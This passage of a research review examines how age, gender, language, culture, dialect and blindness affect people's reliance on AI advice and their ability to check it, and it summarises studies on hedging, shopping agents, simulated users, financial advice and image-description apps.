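The survey can estimate only the difference between *a*, the effect of ageing by one year, and *g*, the effect of being born one year later. If trust is 0.01 points higher for each additional year of age, people may gain 0.01 points with each year they age. Equally, ageing may have no effect, and each later year of birth may lower trust by 0.01 points. More participants would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

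Cohn and colleagues compared statistical models that used age in years with models that used four generations, and kept whichever fitted best. This can show whether trust changes gradually with age or in steps between age groups, but not whether ageing or generation caused the change, because the generations are age bands.

Repeated surveys help separate the effects of age and generation, but they introduce the effect of calendar year. If researchers follow the same people for 20 years, birth year stays constant, but AI changes as the participants age. If they survey a new group of 70-year-olds every few years, age stays constant, but generation and calendar year change together. Separating all three effects requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that one of them is zero.

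Findings from 2005 may therefore not describe older people now. A 70-year-old in 2005 was about 60 when the web began to spread in the mid-1990s, while a 70-year-old in 2026 was about 40 then and may have used computers for much of their career. Ho and colleagues suggested that older people might miss a machine's errors because they have weaker working memory and are less familiar with computers. Weaker working memory may affect each generation as it ages, but unfamiliarity with computers should become less common as people who have used them for decades grow old. The technology has also changed, since Ho's system issued reminders, whereas people can ask a chatbot to explain its answer. The explanation could make errors easier to notice or more convincing.

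The ratings from the youngest group in Cohn and colleagues' sample may not describe today's 18-year-olds. People in that group probably answered in about 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and would now be about 21 to 29. The date is inferred from the sample's age bands, which match the usual birth years of the four generations only if people answered around then.

Online surveys may also miss the older people who differ most from the young, because older people who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. In Enock and Margetts's sample, recruited through Prolific, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite.

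### Gender and education

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested whether gender predicts how far people follow financial advice. They asked 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw a cautious or risky portfolio, assigned at random and recommended by an AI, and could revise their own. Participants' bonuses depended on the simulated returns.

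Most participants (81%) revised their portfolio. Choi and colleagues measured the distance between each portfolio and the AI's recommendation across all eleven percentages. The average distance fell from 0.52 to 0.41. After adjusting for factors such as risk tolerance and attitude to AI, they estimated that men and women moved equally far towards the recommendation (a difference of 0.000), and that people aged 46 to 55 moved 0.003 further than those aged 35 to 45. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.015.

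These results rule out large differences but not moderate ones. The 95% confidence interval for gender runs from about −0.03 to +0.03, so the difference between women and men could be as large as about a quarter of the average movement, in either direction. The age result covers two neighbouring age groups of working people and is no evidence about 70-year-olds. The task also had no single right answer, so the results show how far people followed advice but not whether they were right to follow it.

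People's opinion of their own portfolio was more closely related to how far they followed the AI's advice than their gender or age was. Choi and colleagues found that 27% of participants believed their original portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who were mistaken moved 14% of the way to the AI's recommendation, while everyone else moved 26%. Participants gave this opinion after making their decision, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

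Choi and colleagues recorded education but left it out of these regressions. They did include whether participants answered every question correctly on a quiz about finance and reasoning. Those who did moved 0.041 further towards the advice, but the standard error was 0.032, so the difference could be due to chance.

Gender and education had clearer links with use and attitudes in Enock and Margetts's survey. Men were 7.4 points more positive about language models on a 100-point scale, but had 32% lower odds of using them for personal support. People with a degree had 86% higher odds of using them for practical tasks, but their attitudes differed from other people's by only 0.2 points. The confidence interval excludes differences of more than about 2.4 points in either direction, so this null result is much more precise than those from the pension experiment. Enock and Margetts also included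 gender and education in their analysis of trust, but describe no pattern for either.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 299 American users how they would react to a model that handled information badly, for example by abandoning a correct answer when given a wrong one. Participants said they would trust and use such a model less, and their responses were generally similar across age, gender and education. But the researchers had described the fault to them. In ordinary use, people would have to notice it themselves, and some groups might notice it more often than others.

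### Differences these studies could have missed

A result of "no difference" is informative only if the study was large enough to find one. By the usual standard, a study can detect a difference if it would find it 80% of the time with a 5% significance threshold. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂,

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

The table applies this to simple comparisons between groups. For the luggage experiment, it shows how much the benefit from the aid would have to differ between age groups to be detectable, assuming that half of each group used the aid.

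| Study | Comparison | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| McCarley and colleagues | Benefit from the aid, 45 young and 45 older adults | about 1.2 |
| Hensch and colleagues | 19 younger and 17 older adults | 0.93 |
| Rovira and colleagues | 86 younger and 52 older adults | 0.49 |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Two halves of 299 users | 0.32 |
| Choi and colleagues | 200 men and 200 women | 0.28 |
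| Cohn and colleagues | 352 people aged 18–26 and 380 aged 58–77 | 0.21 |

Rovira and colleagues found no overall age difference, but this is compatible with Bailey and Leon's meta-analysis. If older people were more trusting by 0.22 standard deviations, a comparison of 86 people with 52 would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Rovira and colleagues had calculated that 126 participants would be enough to detect an effect size of 0.2, but a simple comparison of two age groups would need about 390 people in each to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

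Enock and Margetts's large sample also leaves only about 670 people per topic, because each person rated trust on just two of six topics. The survey could therefore reliably detect only increases of about 16% or more in the odds of trust per decade of age. The increases it found were slightly smaller, so the effect of age may not differ between the three topics where it was clear and the three where it was not.

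Of the studies in the table, only the one by Cohn and colleagues could reliably detect an age difference as small as the one in the meta-analysis, and it measured ratings. The luggage experiment measured whether an aid improved people's decisions, but it could reliably detect only a very large age difference in how much the aid helped.

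## Languages and national cultures

Comparing countries, such as the nine in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, has the same weakness as comparing age groups. Each group contains different people, and the national samples may also differ in education, wealth and who joins online panels. Languages are easier to compare fairly because many people speak two and can take the same test in both.

### The same readers in two languages

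In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how bilingual participants respond to epistemic markers in an AI's answers. These are phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "It's definitely", a strong marker, and "I think", a weak marker or hedge.

They recruited 45 people on Prolific who were bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, with the order of the languages randomized. A question might ask for the capital of Kiribati. Below each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose to use the AI's response or look up the answer later.

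Someone who likes AI, knows little geography or clicks through surveys quickly will do so in both languages. These traits therefore drop out when the researchers subtract one half of the test from the other:

(personal tendency + effect of Japanese) − (personal tendency + effect of English) = effect of Japanese − effect of English

The subtraction doesn't remove differences within a person, such as reading one language less easily than the other. Participants rated their own proficiency as advanced, but nobody tested it. Bilingual people may also read Japanese differently from people who speak only Japanese.

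Participants chose to rely on confidently worded answers 65.42% of the time, averaged over the four languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (78.9%) and lowest in French (54.5%). The English rate of 66.3% is an average over all three bilingual groups, so the gaps between it and the other rates also reflect some differences between people. For example, the French rate is 12 points below the English average, but Rathi and colleagues report that participants treated French markers roughly as they treated English ones. The French speakers probably relied on the AI less in both languages.

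### Combining the model's errors with readers' reliance

Relying on a confidently worded answer does harm only if the answer is wrong. To measure how often such answers are wrong, Rathi and colleagues put 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to three language models in five languages, with sample answers that showed how to express certainty or doubt. Crowd workers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and the researchers trained a classifier on these ratings to label the other two models' answers.

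GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Part of this gap comes from its lower overall accuracy in Mandarin, which was 76%, compared with 81% in English. It also worded 80% of its Mandarin answers confidently, but only 42% of its English ones, so more of its confident Mandarin answers were probably to questions that were hard for it.

The English figure is based on only 29% of GPT-4o's English answers, because Rathi and colleagues discarded answers without a marker. In Japanese, 77% of answers included one. If GPT-4o left out markers more often on some kinds of question, the English and Japanese error rates come from different mixes of questions.

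Rathi and colleagues combine the two halves of the study into one measure:

over-reliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

Out of 100 confidently worded answers from GPT-4o in Japanese, about 12 would be wrong and people would rely on them anyway (0.1485 × 0.7891 = 0.117). In English, the number would be about 7 (0.1126 × 0.6634 = 0.075).

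| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18% |
| Confident answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% | not tested |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% | unknown |

Rathi and colleagues excluded Mandarin from the reliance test because the models rarely hedged in it, leaving too few hedged phrases to show people. The test therefore does not measure how readers respond in Mandarin, the language with the most confident errors.

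The risk of relying on a wrong but confident answer from GPT-4o was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. The model's errors contributed more to this difference than readers' behavior did. Its confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese, and people relied on them 1.19 times as often.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That had to be true in the experiment, because nobody saw the answers. In ordinary use, people see the whole answer and may recognise a mistake. The two rates also come from different material, one from exam questions and the other from geography trivia.

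### Why hedging in Japanese may not protect readers

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. Weak markers made up 59% of its markers in Japanese and about 4% in English, which broadly matches how people use the two languages. Participants still relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whatever the strength of the marker.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that readers discount hedges in Japanese because they are so common. Suppose an English speaker says "I think" 20% of the time when sure and 80% of the time when unsure, while a Japanese speaker uses the equivalent phrase 70% of the time when sure and 90% when unsure. If both are unsure half the time, the English speaker is unsure in 80% of the cases where they use the phrase (80 ÷ (80 + 20)), but the Japanese speaker in only 56% (90 ÷ (90 + 70)). A reader used to Japanese would therefore be right to give the phrase less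 weight.

The way the researchers grouped the phrases may exaggerate the difference. GPT-4o's most common weak phrases in Japanese include plain equivalents of "I think it is X", while its most common weak phrases in English, such as "It might be X", express more doubt. People might reasonably rely more on "I think it is X" than on "It might be X" in any language. The grouping can't explain the whole result, because participants also relied more on confident wording in Japanese than in English.

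Discounting a hedge is also not always a mistake. GPT-4o got 77% of the Japanese exam questions right overall and 85% of those it answered confidently. If the overall figure also holds for answers with markers, its less confident answers were right at least 71% of the time, so someone who ignored the hedge would usually have got the right answer.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that readers' discounting cancels out the benefit of the extra hedging. Their risk measure can't confirm this, because it covers only confidently worded answers and ignores how often the model gives them. A full measure would add up the risk over every kind of wording:

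total risk = sum over wordings of (how often the model uses it × how often it is then wrong × how often people rely on it)

In English, confident answers contribute 0.42 × 7.5%, or about 3.1%, to the total risk. In Japanese, they make up at most 41% of answers, since 59% are hedged, and they contribute less than in English if they make up less than about 27%. The total also includes hedged answers, which are much more common in Japanese. The extra hedging could therefore lower the total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how often people rely on hedged answers that are wrong.

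The models are also old. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models came out in mid-2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Even among these three, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. The risk in Japanese was 12% with GPT-4o and 55% with the smallest Llama model, which did not officially support Japanese. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems. Readers' habits probably change more slowly, although people have had two more years to get used to chatbots.

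*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents a benchmark of how people interpret hedging phrases in seven languages, including Japanese and Chinese. The benchmark represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number because speakers of the same language disagree about what a phrase means. The paper reports a consistent performance gap between English and the other languages. However, the benchmark covers how people interpret a phrase, not whether they act on it, so it doesn't replicate the reliance test.

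### Students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

National cultures may affect reliance independently of wording. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018), Chien, Lewis and colleagues tested 360 students, 120 each from one university in the United States, one in Taiwan and one in Turkey. The students supervised five simulated drones with the help of a target finder, which drew a box around a suspected target and used colour to show how likely it was to be real. Before deciding whether to attack, they could ask for a sharper image, which took three seconds to appear. After each decision, they found out whether it was right. The target finder was 80% reliable for half of the students and 60% reliable for the other half.

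Chien and colleagues based their predictions on a theory that divides cultures into three types. In "dignity" cultures, such as the United States, people trust others until they have a reason not to. In "face" cultures, such as Taiwan, stable hierarchies lead people to accept authority. In "honour" cultures, such as Turkey, people are slow to trust and watch for signs that someone is taking advantage of them. The theory implied that Turkish students would trust the automation least and check it more than American students.

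| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire** | | | |
| General trust in automation (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| **Behaviour** | | | |
| Decisions for which students checked the sharper image | 48% | 51% | 42% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Followed wrong advice after the first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |

The Turkish students reported the least trust, but they also checked the least. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have expected them to be the most careful group. All three groups agreed with the target finder's alerts about equally often, so the agreement rate would not have shown the difference either. The Turkish students accepted fewer correct alerts than the other two groups, and more false ones than the Americans.

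The figures for behaviour after the first failure are hard to interpret because, under Chien and colleagues' definitions, they imply that the target finder was wrong in about 58–68% of these cases, although it was meant to be wrong in only 20–40%. The results for whole sessions are firmer evidence. Among students with the more reliable target finder, the Turkish group made the right decision 78% of the time and the American group 84%. Always following the target finder would have led to the right decision about 80% of the time.

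*Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes how the same students also had to stop the drones from colliding. When the software predicted a collision, it offered a new route. It showed some students neither the reason nor the route itself. For others, it marked where the collision would happen. Its alerts were right 90% of the time, and the new routes always avoided the danger.

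When the software gave no reason, Taiwanese students accepted 11.3 routes on average, about twice as many as the American and Turkish students (5.5). When it marked the collision point, the averages rose to 14.7 and 13.2 respectively, and the countries no longer differed significantly. The Taiwanese and American students gave similar trust ratings, so those ratings would not have predicted the gap. The difference between groups depended on the interface, as it did with the tutors who followed more wrong advice once the AI gave reasons.

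By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the Taiwanese students in Chien and colleagues' study relied on the advice most appropriately, and the other two groups under-relied. The advice was right nine times out of ten, and accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones, with a few unnecessary detours. Chien and colleagues nevertheless call the Taiwanese students' behaviour automation bias, which their theory predicted for a face culture. The Americans made up for under-relying by rerouting more drones by hand. Their drones suffered no more collision damage than the Taiwanese students' drones, while the Turkish students' drones suffered more.

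The Turkish students therefore made opposite mistakes in the two tasks. They accepted more false alerts about targets than the Americans did, but rejected most of the good routes when they could not see the reason for them. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks could conclude that Turkish users rely on automation too much or too little, depending on the task.

Culture also may not have caused any of these differences. With only one country for each type of culture, anything else that distinguishes the three countries or universities could be responsible. The Turkish students used a computer for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. The Americans studied information science, while the others studied business. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. The differences between countries were also small compared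 with those among students from the same country. Nationality accounts for about 5% of the variation in accepting correct alerts and 2% of the variation in rejecting false ones, after excluding variation due to workload and the target finder's reliability.

Chien and colleagues also report that trust predicted how many unexplained routes students accepted in Turkey (r = 0.44) and the United States (r = 0.27), but not clearly in Taiwan (r = 0.17). If these differences are real, a trust questionnaire is more useful in some countries than in others. But each correlation comes from about 30 students, measured twice, which is too few to show that the correlations differ.

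### Stated trust in 47 countries

Surveys can cover many more countries than experiments like these. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal information. The share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland, with Japan at 28%. It averaged 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones.

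Some of these results are the opposite of what the experiments would suggest. The Japanese public is among the least willing to trust AI, yet Rathi and colleagues' participants relied on it most in Japanese. Turkey scored higher on trust than the United States (4.4 versus 3.8 out of 7), but Chien and colleagues' Turkish students scored lower than their American students. These studies asked different people different questions in different years, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that a country's rank in one study is a poor guide to its rank in another.

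National levels of trust can also change quickly. The share of people in Japan willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. Different people answered each time, but a fall this large suggests that the survey measures reactions to current events and products as well as lasting cultural traits.

The samples from poorer countries are probably less representative of the public than those from richer ones. In the Nigerian sample, 78% had a degree, compared with 35% in the Finnish one. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education, but this adjustment can't show what Nigerians who never join online panels think of AI.

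Even a perfect sample would not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, because the survey gives them no right or wrong advice to accept or reject. Suppose that 79% of people in one country and 25% in another always follow an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions, and everyone else always rejects its advice. The average person in the first country would follow 16 wrong answers and reject 17 right ones. In the second, the average person would follow 5 wrong answers and reject 60 right ones. The more trusting country would over-rely more but make about half as many errors. If the AI were right on only 20 questions, the less trusting country would make fewer errors, even though the trust scores would be the same.

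One survey question asked more directly about behaviour, and about two-thirds of employees said they had relied on an AI's output at work without evaluating it. Their answers depend on what they remember and are willing to admit, and don't show how often the output was wrong.

National averages also hide most of the variation between people. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan et al., 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. The share who did so ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the United Kingdom. Among these users, British and American people reported the most trust. But after adjusting for traits such as age, religion and social status, country of residence accounted for only about 6% of the remaining variation in trust.

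Amat-Lefort and colleagues take this figure as a sign that demographic traits matter more than country, but it doesn't show that, because it describes the variation left after accounting for those traits. The other 94% is variation between people in the same country, which neither nationality nor the demographic traits in the survey explain. Country might matter more in a survey that included places as different as Nigeria and Finland.

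## When the AI works less well for some users or is harder for them to check

Two groups can follow an AI's advice equally often but get different results if the AI gives one of them worse answers. Suppose each group asks 100 questions and follows every answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time for one group and 75% for the other, the first group acts on 10 wrong answers and the second on 25. Both groups have a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, so neither ratio shows the difference.

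The table combines the AI's accuracy with the time a check takes, and assumes that a check always reveals a mistake.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed by someone who never checks, out of 100 | 10 | 25 |
| Checks needed to find one error, on average | 10 | 4 |
| Time to find one error, if a check takes 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
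| Time to find one error, if a check takes 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

The stakes matter as well, so checking pays when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

People have more reason to check an AI's answers when it is less accurate for them, but checking is less worthwhile when it is slow. Some groups face both lower accuracy and slower checks. If they can't check an answer and a mistake would do serious harm, they may do best to ignore the AI.

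### A shopping agent and two dialects

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one AI agent served different people equally well, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant played a customer in four of 18 online shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and the agent ran on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded if it left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave the customer all the required information.

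The American participants were either White people who mostly used Standard American English or Black people who mostly used African American English. The agent succeeded more often with the first group, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001).

| Age | Standard American English | African American English | Gap, in percentage points |
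|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

Each combination of age and dialect had about 40 people, except that there were only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 and over. If we treat each conversation as independent, the 18.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with age, but they analysed each age group separately. The gap is 10.5 points wider in the oldest group than in the youngest, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so chance could explain the increase.

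Most of the gap came from errors of detail, in which the agent took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to choose. These errors occurred in 39% of tasks with speakers of African American English and 25% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may not have caused all of them. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations from across the study, they attributed 62% to the participant alone and about 24% to the agent alone.

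The agent therefore worked less well for one group, though perhaps not because it misunderstood their dialect. Participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers did not select them by how they wrote to the agent. Each dialect group also contained people of only one race, so the experiment can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. With about 40 people per country, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more, so it doesn't show that the agent worked equally well across countries. All participants described themselves as proficient in English, so the study left out the people most likely to have trouble.

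A failed order does more harm if the customer believes it went through. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people complete τ-bench's 165 tasks with a newer agent, based on GPT-5.2. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, participants judged 71% to be successful. They may have overlooked errors in a database they could not see, which would be over-reliance. Zhou and colleagues instead blame the check, which can reject acceptable solutions. If they are right, the success rates in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment may be too low for every group.

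### Simulated users

Developers often test agents on simulated users, which are language models that play the customer, because this is cheaper than recruiting people. Seshadri and colleagues tested how well simulated users predicted the results with real ones. They first ran the tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from no successes in five runs to five out of five. At each level, they took the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, ignoring its direction. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels with more human conversations:

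average error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|)

The agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its success rate with people by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English, 20.3 for speakers of African American English, and 15.1 for all the Americans together. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. If each of the six difficulty levels had a sixth of the conversations, these two levels contributed (30.8 + 21.0) ÷ 6 = 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1-point average.

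An overall success rate can hide such errors. The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 50.6% of those with speakers of Standard American English. These rates nearly match because overestimates at some levels cancelled out underestimates at others. With speakers of African American English, the agent's success rate was 10.6 points lower than with simulated users, so the average error had to be at least about that large. The larger error for this group therefore partly reflects the first finding, since the same prediction can't be accurate for two groups with different success rates.

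The method probably inflates the error for everyone. The five simulated runs that determined each task's difficulty also served as the prediction. A task that failed all five times may have done so by chance, and might succeed if the researchers ran it again. This is regression to the mean, which also distorted the analysis of weak and strong radiologists. Small groups inflate the error further. With only 22 people, even a perfect simulation would have an average error of about 6 points by chance. Neither problem easily explains the difference between the dialects, because the predictions were the same for both and the two groups were large when all ages were combined.

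Changing the instructions for the simulated users reduced the average error for some groups and raised it for others. The simulated users had used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people. Telling them to be less polite reduced the average error for speakers of African American English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving them a typical name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but raised it for Kenyans by 8.6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a language model told to play a member of a group will predict that group's results.

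Simulated users can also make an agent look better than it is. When Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users tended to give all the details at once and made fewer accusations when something went wrong. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. A test of over-reliance needs to measure how often people object to an agent's mistakes, and it can't do this with simulated users that are too cooperative. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then testing on a smaller set of tasks with real people.

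### Financial advice that depends on the question

The quality of an AI's advice can also depend on what people ask. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) collected prompts from 1,000 American adults, who described their finances and asked for advice on spending and investing. The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its advice every year from age 22. Each simulation used the same sequence of incomes, job losses and market returns, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and the resulting advice.

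Average wealth at 60 was 5.7% lower with prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice than with prompts from those who had. It was 4.1% lower with prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong than from those who got all five right, and also 4.1% lower with women's prompts than with men's. The first gap arose because the model advised the less experienced group to save less, and the gap between women and men arose because it advised women to put less of their money in shares.

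Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether the model was responding to the question or to the person's gender by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that did not reveal gender. When the label matched the writer's gender, the proportion of wealth the model recommended putting in diversified share funds was 1.50 percentage points lower for women than for men. Differences in what women and men had written accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, and the label accounted for the other 0.54. Labels for race had almost no effect, but the model might still respond to subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect.

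Advice that leads to less wealth at 60 isn't always worse, because shares are risky and someone who asks about safe investments may be willing to give up some growth. The label's effect is harder to justify, because the model gave different advice on the same question. Even so, following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to what economists recommend, for instance by increasing their savings. A group that gains less from the advice may therefore still be better off following it than ignoring it. The simulation assumed, without testing, that people would follow the advice.

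### When users cannot see what the AI describes

Many blind people use apps that describe photographs and read text aloud, but they can't check a description at a glance, as a sighted person often can. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in a sentence, and participants could then ask questions about it.

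The first descriptions were reliable, and 92% contained no false details. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, the app gave false information on 122 (22%) and left another 81 unanswered. So 26% of the answers it gave contained false information, close to the error rate in the example above, where accuracy was 75%. When participants asked it to read text or graphics, 46% of its answers (54 of 118) contained false information. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg or the wrong cooking time.

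Participants nonetheless rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 6% of their completed diary entries. Low ratings usually followed errors that participants had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. When one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, the app answered no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Participants would not have known about many other errors, so those errors could not have lowered their ratings.

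These ratings describe trust, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a blind user still can't check an answer by looking, which affects how convincing mistakes are. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), blind and low-vision evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. Sighted people who couldn't see the photograph were not a good substitute for blind evaluators, so testing an app on them would not reliably show how blind users judge its answers.

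### Other ways to check

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind users about how they check AI answers. Many first tried an app in situations where they already knew the answer. One participant tested an app in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar did not sell. Such trials reveal an AI's typical errors without much risk, but the user has to assume that it will make similar errors elsewhere.

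Participants also used touch, sound and context to catch errors. One app identified a package as a possible ice pop or ice cream bar, but the package's owner could feel that it was corn on the cob. Others recognised "dot corn" as a misreading of "dot com". These methods fail when an error is plausible, as when an app read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October but the date was 10 January.

Knowing the subject helps in the same way. In interviews reported in *More Than Just Access* (2026), participants found answers easiest to check when they already had background knowledge, and one caught a measurement error this way. People therefore have more trouble checking an AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects, where they need its help more.

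Many blind and low-vision users turn to a sighted person for important questions. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) preferred to check medication labels and medical reports with a sighted person or several AI tools, and one in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) would always double-check an answer about medicine. This fits the rule that checking is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. But sighted help takes time, may not be available and can mean giving up privacy. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), most participants preferred to judge the quality of their photographs without sighted help.

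Comparing apps doesn't require another person, but it may not settle the question. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room with two apps and still could not tell whether an object was a clock or a hat. Two apps can also agree on a wrong answer. If each is wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 6% of questions. But apps that run on similar models are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

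Even when users notice an error, they may not blame the AI. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* reports that participants often attributed minor errors to their own camera position or lighting. A poor photograph can cause an error, but users who always blame the photograph will not learn how often the AI fails.

AI is also less accurate for some blind users. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software reads printed English text with 99% accuracy and printed Arabic with less than 75%. Their participants described failures with Korean and Khmer text, and with products from a Mexican shop. A blind person who reads Arabic may therefore have to check far more answers than one who reads English, with no easier way to check them.

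### Making checks cheaper

An app could do some of the comparing for its users. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* with 15 blind and low-vision people, who had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. They got a single AI description for some images and, for others, a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed.

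Participants flagged 0.53 claims per image with a single description and 2.62 with the summary. The number of factual errors they correctly identified rose from 7 to 63, while false alarms rose only from 5 to 13. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7.

The increase in errors caught overstates how much better people became at noticing them, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The researchers also chose difficult or ambiguous images, for which lower trust was reasonable. The experiment doesn't show whether the summary would make people doubt accurate descriptions of clear photographs. When participants had the summary, nearly all the claims they flagged were ones on which the descriptions differed, so they would probably miss an error that all three models made.

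## Habits of thought and who follows a wrong chatbot

Even when an AI's answer is easy to check, some people check it and others don't. One would expect people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, to check more and follow fewer wrong answers. Several experiments have tested this, and have also examined trust in AI and the habit of leaving decisions to others. Their results seem to conflict.

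### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the pair cost $1.20.

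Participants given a GPT-4o chat beside each puzzle could choose whether to open it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chat and 121 did not. Those with the chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

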